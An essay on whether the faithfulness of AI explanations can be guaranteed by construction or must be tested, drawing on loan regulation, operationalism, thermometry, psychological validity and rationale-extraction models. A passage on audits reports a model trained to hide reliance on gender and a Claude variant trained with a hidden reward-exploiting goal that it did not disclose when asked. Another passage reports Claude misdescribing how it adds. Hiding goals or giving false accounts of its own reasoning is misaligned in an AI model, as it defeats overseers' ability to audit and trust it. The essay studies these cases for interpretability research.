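# Whether the Faithfulness of AI Explanations Can Be Secured by Definition or Must Be Tested

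## What a faithful explanation is, and two ways to vouch for one

An explanation of an AI model is an account of how the model arrived at an output, such as a medical diagnosis or a decision to refuse a loan. The explanation is faithful if what it states about the model's computation is true. Such accounts are needed because of the way engineers build neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and a training process adjusts its settings, often billions of numbers called weights, until the outputs are good. Engineers design that process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that result, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

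Some methods for explaining neural networks guarantee that every explanation they produce meets a stated standard. Others produce a hypothesis that someone then has to test. How far a guarantee can replace a test depends on what the guarantee covers.

### Kinds of explanation

The simplest explanations score each word of the input text for its importance to the output and highlight the words that score highest. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists several ways to get the scores. One is to delete or mask each word in turn and measure how much the output changes. Another is to calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in the numbers that encode each word. The same methods can score the entries on a loan application.

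Other explanations describe what happens inside the network. A network works in layers, and its internal state at each layer is a vector (a list of numbers) called an activation. A language model has one such vector for each position in the text. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something a person can name, such as "Texas". Features seldom line up with the network's individual units, its neurons. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that a network can represent far more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and a single neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated things. Much recent work therefore looks for features as directions in the space of activations. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that, according to the explanation, carries out a particular behaviour. One well-studied circuit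 completes repeated phrases. If "Aunt Sally" appears early in a text and "Aunt" comes up again, one part of the circuit finds the earlier "Aunt", and another part copies the word that followed it.

Other explanations are written accounts, ordinary sentences about why a model gave an answer. The model may write them before the answer, as step-by-step reasoning, or after it, or a second model may write them using the first one's activations as input. Written accounts are the easiest explanations to read but among the hardest to check. An experimenter can test a highlighted word by deleting it from the input and seeing what happens to the output, but can't do this with a free-text rationale because, as Sun notes, it was never in the input.

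Finding a piece of information inside a network does not show that the network uses it. A small classifier trained on a loan model's activations might accurately predict the applicant's sex even if sex has no effect on the decision. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, cites an experiment in which language models encoded the tense and grammatical number of words although neither was relevant to the task.

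To find out what a network uses, researchers intervene by changing the input or an activation and seeing what follows. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, and found features for Texas active on the way to the answer, "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that the model was using the state as an intermediate step. Interventions can miss some of what a network uses, though. Sharkey and colleagues describe running a model on "the capital of France is" while substituting activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is". This picks out the components that make the difference between Paris and Rome, but reveals nothing about the information the two prompts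 share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a lender uses a neural network to give every application a risk score, and rejects anyone who scores above 50. One applicant scores 60. The lender could tell her that her debts are too high for her income. Most people would find that convincing, but it would be false if the network still output 60 with half the debt or twice the income on the form. The lender could instead give the reason as "age of automobile". She may wonder what her car has to do with it, but this reason would be true if a newer car on the form lowered her score to 45.

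The odd reason comes from actual regulation. US creditors must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of that rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The Bureau gives age of automobile as an example of a reason that a creditor must disclose even if the applicant cannot see its relevance. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace the requirement to the law's purpose of discouraging discrimination. If inaccurate reasons were acceptable, a creditor could cite something innocuous when the real basis was a protected characteristic such as race. The Bureau withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025 and narrowed another part of the regulation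 in 2026, but creditors must still give accurate reasons.

The two properties that differ in this example are now usually called plausibility and faithfulness, largely because of Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects "the true reasoning process of the model". "Reasoning process" is a loose phrase for what a network does, and a cleaner definition is that an explanation is faithful to the degree that it is true of the computation that produced the output. That computation includes the steps between input and output. Two programs can sort every list identically by entirely different steps, an example Lyu and colleagues use against the assumption that models with the same outputs must share an explanation. So an explanation could predict every decision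 the loan network makes and still be wrong about how the network makes them.

Neither faithfulness nor plausibility guarantees the other. Lyu and colleagues offer two extreme cases. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. Alternatively, one could ask people which factors they would consider themselves, then present their answers as the model's reasons. They would find this explanation entirely plausible, though it has nothing to do with the model. When an explanation looks odd, as "age of automobile" does, either it is wrong or the network really does work in an odd way, and nobody can tell which from the words alone.

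For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a measure of faithfulness. Anyone who needs the explanation doesn't know how the model works, so they can only judge whether it sounds right. Measuring whether an explanation helps people make better decisions doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task by trusting the nicer-looking cases, even though every highlight would be false.

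Convincing false explanations of this sort occur without anyone designing them. Anthropic found that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that approximates the sum and one that works out the last digit. Asked how it got 95, the model describes the standard school method of carrying the 1, probably because its training text contains many explanations of addition that use this method.

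Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. An explanation that people can understand is an approximation that leaves things out, so on some inputs it will not match the model's computation. A critic who looks long enough will find such an input, so every method fails a yes-or-no test. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They would rather grade methods, and suggest two ways to do it. A method might be faithful enough for some models or tasks but not others, or it might be reliable only for some region of the inputs. "Age of automobile" could account well for rejections among people with old cars and badly for everyone else. The proposal is sensible, but a grade does not show where the errors are, and an explanation that is right about 99 rejections in 100 may be wrong about the one that was based on race.

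### A guarantee and a test

One way for the lender to show that "age of automobile" is faithful is to argue from the method that produced it. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo have proposed such a method, which Shanklin and colleagues analyse. It takes the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant, and divides it among the factors on the form. A factor's share is the change in score when that factor switches from the reference value to the applicant's, averaged over all the orders in which the factors could switch. The notice to the applicant then names the factors with the largest shares. If the bank has implemented the method correctly, every notice will be faithful, so nobody needs to check them one by one.

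Guarantees like this have the form *every output of method M satisfies criterion C*. In the bank's case, M is the procedure and C is the requirement that the notice name the factors with the largest shares. When someone proposes C as a criterion of faithfulness, M's explanations are faithful by construction. The guarantee can come from a selection rule, as it does here, from an architecture that makes the explanation part of the model, or from a training objective that rewards explanations for meeting C. Whatever its source, the guarantee leaves open two questions that need separate answers.

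One question is whether C holds as advertised. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, observe that models built to be interpretable are often only partly so. Their example is attention, a mechanism that computes a weighted sum of vectors from different positions in a text. The weights show how much each vector contributes to the sum, but researchers took them to show how much each *word* matters. That does not follow, because earlier parts of the network may already have mixed information from several words into each vector. The criterion that holds is therefore narrower than the one advertised. A guarantee can also rest on properties that the model learned in training and that may not hold on inputs unlike the training data. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat "inherent interpretability" as a claim until someone has verified it.

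The other question is whether C, if it holds, amounts to faithfulness. Suppose a second applicant scores 70 where the reference applicant scores 30, and the network simply adds up its factors. The car accounts for 16 of the 40 points, length of residence for 14 and recent loan applications for 10. If the notice has room for one reason, it will list the car, and C holds exactly. But a newer car alone would bring the score down only to 54, still above the cutoff. So "the car contributed more than anything else" is true and "with a newer car you would have got the loan" is false, and the notice could be read either way. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the problem is general: faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, accuracy requires a definite claim, and explanations of this type leave open which claim is being made. Existing measures assume different claims, so they can rank the same two explanations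 in opposite orders. One could define "faithful" as "satisfies C", a move that philosophers of measurement call operationalism, but the applicant would still not know whether buying a newer car would get them the loan.

C can also hold for a false explanation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) criticize a recent method that scores a written description of an activation by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it. They argue that a description may contain enough information to pick out the right activation and still be wrong about what that activation does.

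The alternative to a guarantee is a test that the explanation could fail. If debt was the reason for the rejection, a smaller debt should lower the score. It doesn't, so the explanation is wrong, however convincing it seems. Šekrst and Geld think a check is worth having because it can refute an explanation. They too treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, so they would credit an explanation in proportion to the predictions it gets right. The test also has to be independent of how the explanation was produced. If the lender settled on the car because changing it moved the score, repeating that change on the same form would add no evidence, but trying it on other applicants would.

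Tests have weaknesses too. Lyu and colleagues class some as axiomatic, meaning that they check for properties any faithful explanation should have. These tests can disprove faithfulness but never prove it, although confidence may reasonably grow with each test passed. Tests can also mislead, as when blanking out the income on the form makes the score jump merely because the network has never processed a form without an income. Still, such a test gives evidence about the claim people want to rely on, though only in the cases tried, whereas a guarantee covers every case but establishes only C. Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have too often presented hypotheses as conclusions, and they want validation that goes well beyond checking whether an explanation looks right.

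The difference matters in audits, where investigators examine a model for deception or other dangerous properties, because developers can train a model so that its explanations look harmless. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to put very little attention on words such as "he" and "she" while still relying on gender for its predictions. Anyone who took the attention weights as the explanation would have missed that reliance. A model with a hidden goal, an objective that shapes its behaviour but that it does not disclose, poses a harder form of the same problem. Anthropic describes a variant of Claude that researchers trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its outputs during training. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked directly, but features related to it appeared in the model's activations.

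Those researchers knew the model's goal because they had put it there. Šekrst and Geld stress that nobody knows the goal of an ordinary production model. An auditor of the loan network can change the car on the form and run the network again, but a fluent description of a production model's aims has no such field to change. The auditor must first work out what the model would do differently if the description were false.

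## What operational definitions can and cannot settle

An operational definition defines a concept by a procedure for measuring it. Examples include "hunger is the number of hours since an animal last ate" and "an explanation is faithful if it satisfies criterion C". Such definitions are attractive because anyone can settle an argument by running the procedure. But running it doesn't establish whether the result is a measure of hunger or faithfulness. Scientists and philosophers argued over this kind of question for much of the twentieth century, mostly using lengths, temperatures and intelligence tests as examples.

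### Bridgman's proposal

The physicist Bridgman made the boldest case for operational definitions in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), where he held that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". On his view, anyone who can measure the length of any object knows all there is to know about what "length" means.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes Percy Bridgman's practical reasons for thinking this way. At Harvard, Bridgman reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and every known gauge broke down. He had to invent new ones, which made it hard to avoid asking what "pressure" meant where no gauge worked. Einstein's theory of special relativity also shook him. Physicists had taken for granted that two distant events either happen at the same time or don't. Einstein asked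 how anyone would tell, and proposed sending light from each event to the midpoint between them to see whether the two beams arrive together. Observers in relative motion can all follow this procedure correctly and still disagree. Bridgman thought physicists would have been ready for that result if they had paid attention to their procedures all along.

Bridgman's main example was length. Surveyors can measure a house lot by laying a rod end to end and counting. For a large tract of land, they measure only a base line this way, then sight distant landmarks from its two ends and calculate the other distances from the angles. The calculation assumes that light travels in straight lines and that triangles made of light beams obey ordinary geometry. Bridgman concluded that the surveyors had replaced the concept of "tactual" length with a different concept, "optical" length, and that strictly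 the two should have different names. Using one name is convenient and does no harm while the two procedures give the same number wherever surveyors can carry out both, but more accurate instruments might one day reveal a difference.

Bridgman found a problem with measuring very small lengths that is directly relevant to explanations of neural networks. Physicists calculate the spacing between layers of atoms in a crystal from X-ray measurements, using an equation from the wave theory of light. They can check the theory by using the spacing and the crystal's density to work out the weights of its atoms, then using those weights to predict the densities of other crystals. The predictions are correct. But physicists calculated the diameter of an electron from the equations of electrodynamics, which nobody had tested at such a small scale. Testing them would have required measuring lengths at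 that scale, and the only way to do that was with the same equations. Bridgman called this a "vicious circle". Both numbers depend on theory, but physicists can also check the crystal spacing against something they measure in another way.

Bridgman also concluded that a question is meaningless if no procedure could answer it. One of his examples is whether everything in the solar system, including measuring rods, might be changing size together as it moves through space. Giving up that question is no great loss, but the claim that procedures are all there is to meaning was too strong. Chang recounts that in 1938 Bridgman admitted it was "obviously going too far when taken out of context", and described meaning more broadly, as the conditions under which he would use a term. At a symposium in 1953 he complained that in operationalism he had "created a Frankenstein". He also accepted that some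 good concepts, such as the stress inside a solid body, are only indirectly connected to anything a physicist does in a laboratory.

The original version is still worth examining because the claim that a measure is right by definition depends on that version.

### A measure that cannot be wrong

The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out in 1972 that if the original version is true, and a concept has no content beyond the procedure that defines it, there is no point in asking whether the procedure is valid. It is automatically valid, as is every rival procedure for the concept that it defines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, realists about measurement, who think that quantities have values whether or not anyone measures them, argue that without such values it is hard to say what scientists mean by "error", or why they work so hard to reduce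 it. For example, a ruler that gives 30 centimetres for a 29-centimetre board is in error only if the board has a length that doesn't depend on the measurement.

The best-known case comes from psychology. "Intelligence is what the tests test," wrote the psychologist Edwin Boring in a 1923 magazine article, *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*. He called the definition narrow and meant it only as a starting point, until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. But a page later he used it to reject the complaint that people who work slowly but accurately get unfairly low scores. He compared intelligence to the power of an engine. Slow workers have less of it and climb the hill in low gear, he argued, and if their ride is smoother, that is a special ability and "not intelligence as the tests test it". This reply rules out any complaint that the tests miss part of intelligence,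 because any ability they miss is by definition something else. Boring even applied it to army surgeons who were plainly competent but had scored badly, concluding that they must have become competent relatively late. That is a factual claim about the careers of particular people, and the only evidence he offered for it was the scores and the comparison with an engine.

The article also shows that giving a familiar word a new technical definition doesn't remove its old meaning. Army psychologists had found that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen, and the public was alarmed at the idea of a nation of fourteen-year-olds. Boring explained that the phrase meant only that performance on these tests stops improving at about that age, while skill and knowledge keep growing. He wished that psychologists had chosen a more technical term than "intelligence." Newspaper readers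 had no reason to care about a number that only recorded performance on the tests, so their alarm depended on the word's old meaning.

A second objection is that operational definitions produce too many concepts. Bridgman accepted that every new procedure creates a new concept. If a mercury thermometer and a gas thermometer measure two different quantities, then every law about temperature becomes a separate law for each instrument. The philosopher Carl Hempel argued in 1966 that concepts would multiply without end and defeat science's aim of giving a simple, unified account of what we observe. He had already suggested a way to avoid this in 1954. On his view, procedures specify only part of a theoretical term's meaning and the surrounding theory supplies the rest, so several procedures can bear on a single concept.

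Scientists often replace a measuring procedure with one they consider better. But if the old procedure defined the quantity, the new one can only measure something else. Chang's account of Josiah Wedgwood, the eighteenth-century potter, shows how little this resembles what people actually do. Wedgwood wanted to know how hot his kilns were, but mercury boils at those temperatures. He noticed that pieces of clay shrink in great heat, and made a scale on the assumption that the shrinkage beyond red heat is proportional to the temperature. By Bridgman's original standard, Wedgwood had created a new concept, so his scale could not be wrong.

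Wedgwood and others wanted to know how his clay scale related to ordinary temperatures, so he connected the two through the expansion of silver and arrived at figures such as 21,877°F for his air-furnace. The chemist John Frederic Daniell did not believe them. Wedgwood's figures put the melting point of silver at four and a half times red heat, but any chemist who worked with silver crucibles knew from experience that silver melts very soon after it glows bright red. Daniell did not need a better thermometer to object, because he relied on rough facts about fuel, draught and melting that everybody already accepted as facts about temperature. The scale could not be faulted as a record of how much clay had shrunk, but it was badly wrong as a scale of temperature.

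### The standard metre

One might reply that some measurements must be correct by stipulation, or measuring could never start. Until 1960 the standard metre was a metal bar, and it seems silly to ask whether that bar was a metre long.

The philosopher Saul Kripke argues in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that a stipulation of this kind can fix a word's reference without giving its meaning. Suppose someone stipulates that one metre is the length of a certain stick at a certain moment. "One metre" then names that length, but it does not mean "whatever length the stick has at that moment". If somebody had heated the stick just beforehand, it would have been longer than one metre. The person who makes the stipulation therefore knows without measuring that the stick is a metre long at that moment, even though it could have been a different length.

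On this account, there is a measurement that cannot be wrong, but the guarantee covers only one stick at one moment. It doesn't cover a ruler copied from the stick, or the stick itself a year later, when it may have shrunk. It also doesn't explain what length is. Chang remarks that the whole world could agree on the bar in Paris without coming close to capturing everything we mean by "length". People must already have some grasp of length to understand that the announcement is about how long the stick is, and not how heavy.

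An operational definition either replaces a concept with a procedure or uses a procedure to identify a property. If it replaces the concept, the procedure cannot be wrong, but its result won't interest anyone who cared about the original concept. If it identifies a property, the procedure may turn out to be a poor guide to that property in other cases.

### Thermometers and the circle

Using a measurement procedure to identify a property seems easy when everyone can see the property, as with the length of a stick. Temperature was harder, and physicists took a long time to find a standard they could trust.

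A simple mercury thermometer works as follows. Mark the height of the mercury in melting ice and again in steam, call these 0 and 100, and divide the distance between them into equal steps. If the height at some moment is *h*, the temperature is

$$T = 100 \times \frac{h - h_{\text{ice}}}{h_{\text{steam}} - h_{\text{ice}}}.$$

If this formula defines temperature, mercury expands evenly with temperature by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. But one could also define temperature with another liquid, using the same formula. The two thermometers will agree at 0 and at 100, because the formula fixes those two readings, but they will generally disagree in between. If one reads 50 and the other 44 in the same bath of warm water, at least one of the liquids does not expand evenly. To find out which, one would have to plot the volume of each liquid against the true temperature, which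 requires a thermometer already known to be accurate.

What philosophers call the problem of coordination arises whenever someone uses a rule X = *f*(Y) to infer a quantity X that they can't observe from something they can observe, Y. Checking the rule requires values of X, but those values were supposed to come from the rule. *The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology* argues that data alone cannot determine the rule, and that psychology has progressed slowly partly because psychologists have failed to acknowledge the problem.

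The physicist Ernst Mach argued in 1896 that there is no fact about which thermometer fluid expands most evenly until people choose a standard fluid, because "equal intervals of temperature" has no definite meaning before then. According to Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, this makes the choice sound more arbitrary than it was. Physicists settled on the expansion of air in the middle of the nineteenth century after detailed experiments on how well thermometers with different fillings reproduced their own results.

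The French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers without relying on one he already trusted. A body has only one temperature at a time, so if a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must agree when they are in the same bath, even if they differ in details that ought not to matter. Regnault varied those details. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different densities. He could thus reject the ordinary mercury thermometer as a standard for precise work without first knowing the true temperature.

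Regnault's test can only eliminate candidates, though. Thermometers of one type might all agree because they share the same error. Physicists gained more confidence through a long process that Chang calls epistemic iteration. People began with the sense of touch, which sorts things roughly into hotter and colder. They came to trust early instruments because these mostly agreed with touch, and then used the instruments to correct touch when the two disagreed. Better instruments made it possible to test theories of heat more precisely, and the theories helped physicists build better instruments. Each stage starts from the standards of the one before and then revises them. Physicists thus worked out what temperature is and what counts as measuring it together, a little at a time.

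The process is still circular in that nobody could check it against a temperature already known to be true. But it could have failed at many points, and at any of them physicists could bring in an independent check. Suppose somebody uses a mercury thermometer to test whether things expand when they get hotter. On its own, the thermometer would assume the result, since it works only if mercury expands when heated. The solution, given in the encyclopedia's entry on measurement, is to first check it against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which does not rely on the law of thermal expansion. The gas thermometer depends on assumptions too, but they are different ones, so an error in the mercury thermometer is unlikely to reappear in it.

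### Validating a test of something nobody can observe

Psychologists faced the coordination problem with worse instruments and much weaker theories. They use the word "construct" for a property, such as anxiety or intelligence, that nobody can observe directly and that a test is supposed to reveal. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out how one might establish that a test measures a construct when there is no perfect standard to compare it with. They too started from the thermometer, which people first trusted because it agreed with the sense of touch and later trusted more than touch. Intelligence tests had undergone a similar change. Psychologists first valued the Binet scale, an early intelligence test, because children's scores tended to match their teachers' judgements. By 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was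 stupid, psychologists would ask what was distorting the teachers' judgement or holding the child back.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws, rather than from a single procedure. These laws connect the construct with other constructs and, at some points, with things people can observe. A psychologist who thinks of hunger as a bodily need, for example, will not accept "hours since feeding" as equivalent to it, because an animal that has been running about needs food sooner. On their account, researchers validate a test by deriving predictions from the network and checking whether the scores match them.

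Their worked example is an imaginary test, X, whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) X might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, which would also make a student sweat at the news. In the example, X also correlates at 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by members of the student's fraternity, at 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has next to no correlation with social class, career aims or values. The positive results would be expected if X measures anxiety. The near-zero results are just as useful because they count against ambition, which ought to be related to some of those things.

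Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned this into a systematic design in 1959. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and examine all the correlations. Different measures of the same trait should agree (convergent evidence), and measures of different traits should agree less, even when they use the same method (discriminant evidence). If scores on an anxiety questionnaire correlate more strongly with scores on an ambition questionnaire than with friends' ratings of anxiety, both questionnaires are probably measuring how people fill in questionnaires.

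Discriminant evidence matters because a procedure can seem right and still measure something else. Cronbach and Meehl mention research in which psychologists defined empathy operationally, as the ability to predict how somebody would answer a questionnaire after observing that person briefly. The definition seems natural, but a mathematical analysis showed that the scores depend on several characteristics of the judge that affect how he sees anybody. A high score was therefore no evidence that he could read the particular person he had observed.

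Validity in this sense is a matter of degree, and we can sometimes put limits on it. Suppose psychologists define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a proposed creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetical knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the proportion of variation in scores that the two tests share, so at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with success on a laboratory puzzle that requires creativity, a tentative lower limit for creativity's share is 36 per cent. Creativity would then account for between 36 and 84 per cent of the variation, which is a wide range but more informative than just calling the test valid.

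Failed predictions are harder to interpret. The test may be bad, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may not have tested the prediction properly, and the result doesn't show which. Cronbach and Meehl therefore allow researchers to keep the test and change the theory if they then collect new data, since anyone can adjust a theory until it fits existing results. They also observe that people have to share a theory before evidence can settle a disagreement between them. If one psychologist counts only open assault as aggression and another includes suppressed hostility, a result that convinces the second that a test measures aggression will convince the first that it doesn't.

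In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued that this approach confuses validity with the evidence for it, since correlations may help to show that a test is valid but do not make it valid. On their account, a test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabulary, and with many of the things that vocabulary correlates with, but shoe size does not measure vocabulary, because learning more words does not make children's feet grow. Cronbach and Meehl could also rule out shoe size by collecting more correlations, for example among adults, but the realist definition explains why it should be ruled out.

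It also draws attention to the process linking the attribute to the score, which a table of correlations leaves out. Its weakness is that it provides no method for finding out whether the attribute exists or what causes the scores. That still requires correlations, experiments and a theory. The most direct evidence comes from changing the attribute and seeing whether the score changes too, but this is seldom possible with a trait like intelligence.

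In practice, psychologists often do much less than either account demands. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations, although the term "construct validity" is widely used, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. More work of the same kind might not always help. Tal doubts that repeated correction, which worked well in physics, can work as well for questionnaires about well-being, where people disagree on ethical grounds about what to measure.

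### Operational definitions as tools

Operational definitions are still useful, and the people who used them were often more sensible than the doctrine. According to Chang's account of Uljana Feest's historical work, psychologists who offered operational definitions were stating, partially and provisionally, what they would count as a sign of the thing they were studying. Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, treated hunger as time since the last feeding. He did not deny that hunger is a feeling, but he needed to control how hungry his rats were, and he could control how long they went without food. On Feest's reading, such a definition is a research tool that a researcher can revise if it sorts the animals badly. Boring first offered his definition of intelligence in the same spirit, but he went wrong when he used it to answer a criticism of the tests.

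Chang defends a moderate operationalism that keeps Bridgman's demand for measurement procedures but drops the claim that they are all that a concept means. He argues that scientists regularly apply a concept in conditions where their old procedures no longer work, and assume it means the same there because the word and the equations are the same. Asking Bridgman's question, "how would you measure it here?", exposes that assumption. It also protects what Chang calls empirical content, roughly the number of testable relations a theory specifies. That number depends on how many quantities people can measure independently of one another. If physicists define the diameter of an electron as whatever value the equations give, they gain no new way to test the theory. Elina Vessonen defends a similar position for psychology, and thinks it is compatible with a cautious realism about psychological attributes.

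I would add only that the moderate position gives up the thing that made the original one tempting.

 By this standard no procedure certifies itself, and anyone who proposes one has to show that it does its job.

### What carries over to "faithful"

Bridgman's question is worth asking of anyone who calls an explanation faithful. With a stated criterion, other researchers know exactly what someone checked and can repeat it. The problem comes when people use the word to draw conclusions that the criterion doesn't support. One safeguard is to replace the word with a description of the procedure and see whether the conclusion still follows, which it did not for the loan notice that named the car. Like the newspaper readers who learned that their mental age was fourteen, an applicant who hears only that her notice is faithful will take the word in its ordinary sense, because that is the sense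 that matters to her.

The lender could instead use the criterion to point to a property, as Kripke's speaker uses the stick to point to a length. It might start with networks simple enough for people to follow every step, confirm that the criterion picks out the true explanations there, and use "faithful" to mean whatever those explanations have in common. This is a reasonable way to begin, but the criterion's success on a large network would then be a hypothesis, much as Wedgwood's scale depended on a hypothesis about clay.

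Regnault's test also has a counterpart here. The lender's method compares each applicant with an approved reference applicant, who may be one of many equally sensible choices. If two of these choices yield different main reasons for the same rejection, the notices cannot both give *the* main reason. The lender might answer that each notice is true relative to its own reference applicant, but this treats "main reason" as several concepts, as Bridgman did with length. Even if the two notices agree, they may share an error. To detect it, the lender needs further evidence that rests on different assumptions, which physicists had for the crystal but lacked for the electron. The same reasoning applies when researchers dispute which formal criterion of faithfulness is correct. Strict operationalists would have to say that the researchers are not disagreeing, because each criterion defines a separate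 concept.

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, warns that if a research group calls its system more interpretable based on an unvalidated measure, nobody can systematically compare the result with those of other studies. Perrier also makes the bolder claim that what AI *is* depends on how we choose to measure it. What we can say about a network certainly depends on how we measure it. But the loan network added and multiplied particular numbers to produce a score of 60, and it would have done so whatever measure anyone chose afterwards.

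Unlike psychologists, researchers who study neural networks can record every activation, change some of them, and run the network again. Borsboom and his colleagues' first condition, that the thing being measured exists, plainly holds for the computation itself, but it need not hold for every property that people look for in a network. "Deceptive intent" and "hidden goal" are constructs, like anxiety, and an instrument meant to detect one of them may respond reliably to something in the activations even if the model has neither.

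## Input explanations made faithful by a rule

Many explanations name the parts of an input that mattered, such as words in a review or entries on a loan form. Researchers have tried two ways to guarantee that these explanations are faithful. One is to build the model so that only the named parts reach the component that makes the prediction. The other is to divide the output among the inputs with a formula that satisfies certain axioms. The mathematics is sound in both cases, but it supports less than many users of these methods have assumed.

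### Selecting words before predicting

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) splits a text classifier into two networks. The selector reads the whole text and marks each word to keep or drop. The predictor receives only the kept words and produces the output. The kept words, often called a highlight, serve as the explanation. The training data doesn't show which words to keep, so the selector has to learn this from the correct outputs alone.

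Suppose a text *x* has the correct label *y*, and let *z*<sub>t</sub> be 1 if the selector picks word *t* and 0 if it doesn't. Training minimizes the average of this cost over selections sampled from the selector:

$$\text{cost}(z,x,y) = \lVert \text{pred}(z,x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|.$$

The squared term is the predictor's error when it has only the selected words. The λ₁ term penalizes every selected word, which keeps highlights short. The λ₂ term penalizes each start or stop in the selection, so a phrase gets a smaller penalty than the same number of scattered words. Training adjusts both networks together.

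Lei and colleagues tested the design on beer reviews with separate ratings for look, smell and other qualities. In their example, a reviewer gives the look five stars and the model highlights "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". For ratings of appearance, 96 per cent of the selected words came from sentences that people had marked as being about appearance, compared with 81 per cent for an attention model that selected about as many words. This agreement with human readers is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but the case for their faithfulness rests on the design.

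Training the two networks together is difficult because each word is either in or out, with nothing in between to adjust gradually. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, therefore trained the parts separately, in a method called FRESH. They first trained an ordinary classifier on full texts and used it to give each word an importance score, for example from its attention weights. An extractor then kept the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken span. Finally, they trained a new classifier on the extracted text alone. The importance scores don't have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the new one makes the final prediction and receives only the extract.

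Both designs guarantee that unselected words cannot reach the predictor. If two reviews have the same highlight, they get the same prediction, however complicated the predictor is. But the selector reads the whole review, and the guarantee does not cover how it chooses the highlight.

### A comma for bad reviews and a full stop for good ones

Suppose every film review in a collection contains commas and full stops. The selector reads each review, classifies it as positive or negative, and passes on a single full stop for a positive review or a single comma for a negative one. The predictor has learned to output "positive" for a full stop and "negative" for a comma. Given "The plot is thin, the jokes are old. I left early.", the selector highlights the comma and the predictor correctly outputs "negative".

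This predictor is never wrong, and the guarantee holds exactly, since no other part of the review reached it. The highlight would even pass a simple intervention test, because replacing the comma with a full stop flips the predictor's output. But the comma explains nothing about the review, which would have contained one even if the jokes had been new. The words "thin" and "old" determined the rating through their effect on the selector. So although the predictor used only the comma, the model did not rate the review negative because of it.

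The training objective favours this arrangement. With λ₁ and λ₂ both set to 0.01, highlighting a lone comma in the middle of a review adds a penalty of 0.01 for length and 0.02 for starting and stopping, a total of 0.03. Highlighting "the jokes are old", which is real evidence, adds 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06. Neither leads to any prediction error, so the comma has the lower total penalty. The terms that Lei and colleagues added to make highlights readable therefore reward the shortest code.

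Jacovi and Goldberg (2021), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call such cases "Trojan explanations". A highlight could also encode the decision in its position, length or number of capital letters. To test whether real highlights carry this sort of information, they trained a separate classifier to guess a model's decision from the positions of the selected words alone. For FRESH, the classifier was right 11.1 per cent of the time on a dataset where chance is 5 per cent, 35.4 per cent where chance is 25, and 54.2 per cent on film reviews, where chance is 50. Guessing from the highlight's length and its counts of punctuation marks and capitals did between one and four percentage points better for FRESH than guessing from the same counts for the full text.

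These effects are small, and Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that they don't prove that the predictor uses the information. Their appearance in FRESH is still notable, because training the extractor and the final classifier separately prevents them from developing a shared code. The extractor's choices can reveal the label anyway, because they come from a network that has learned to predict it.

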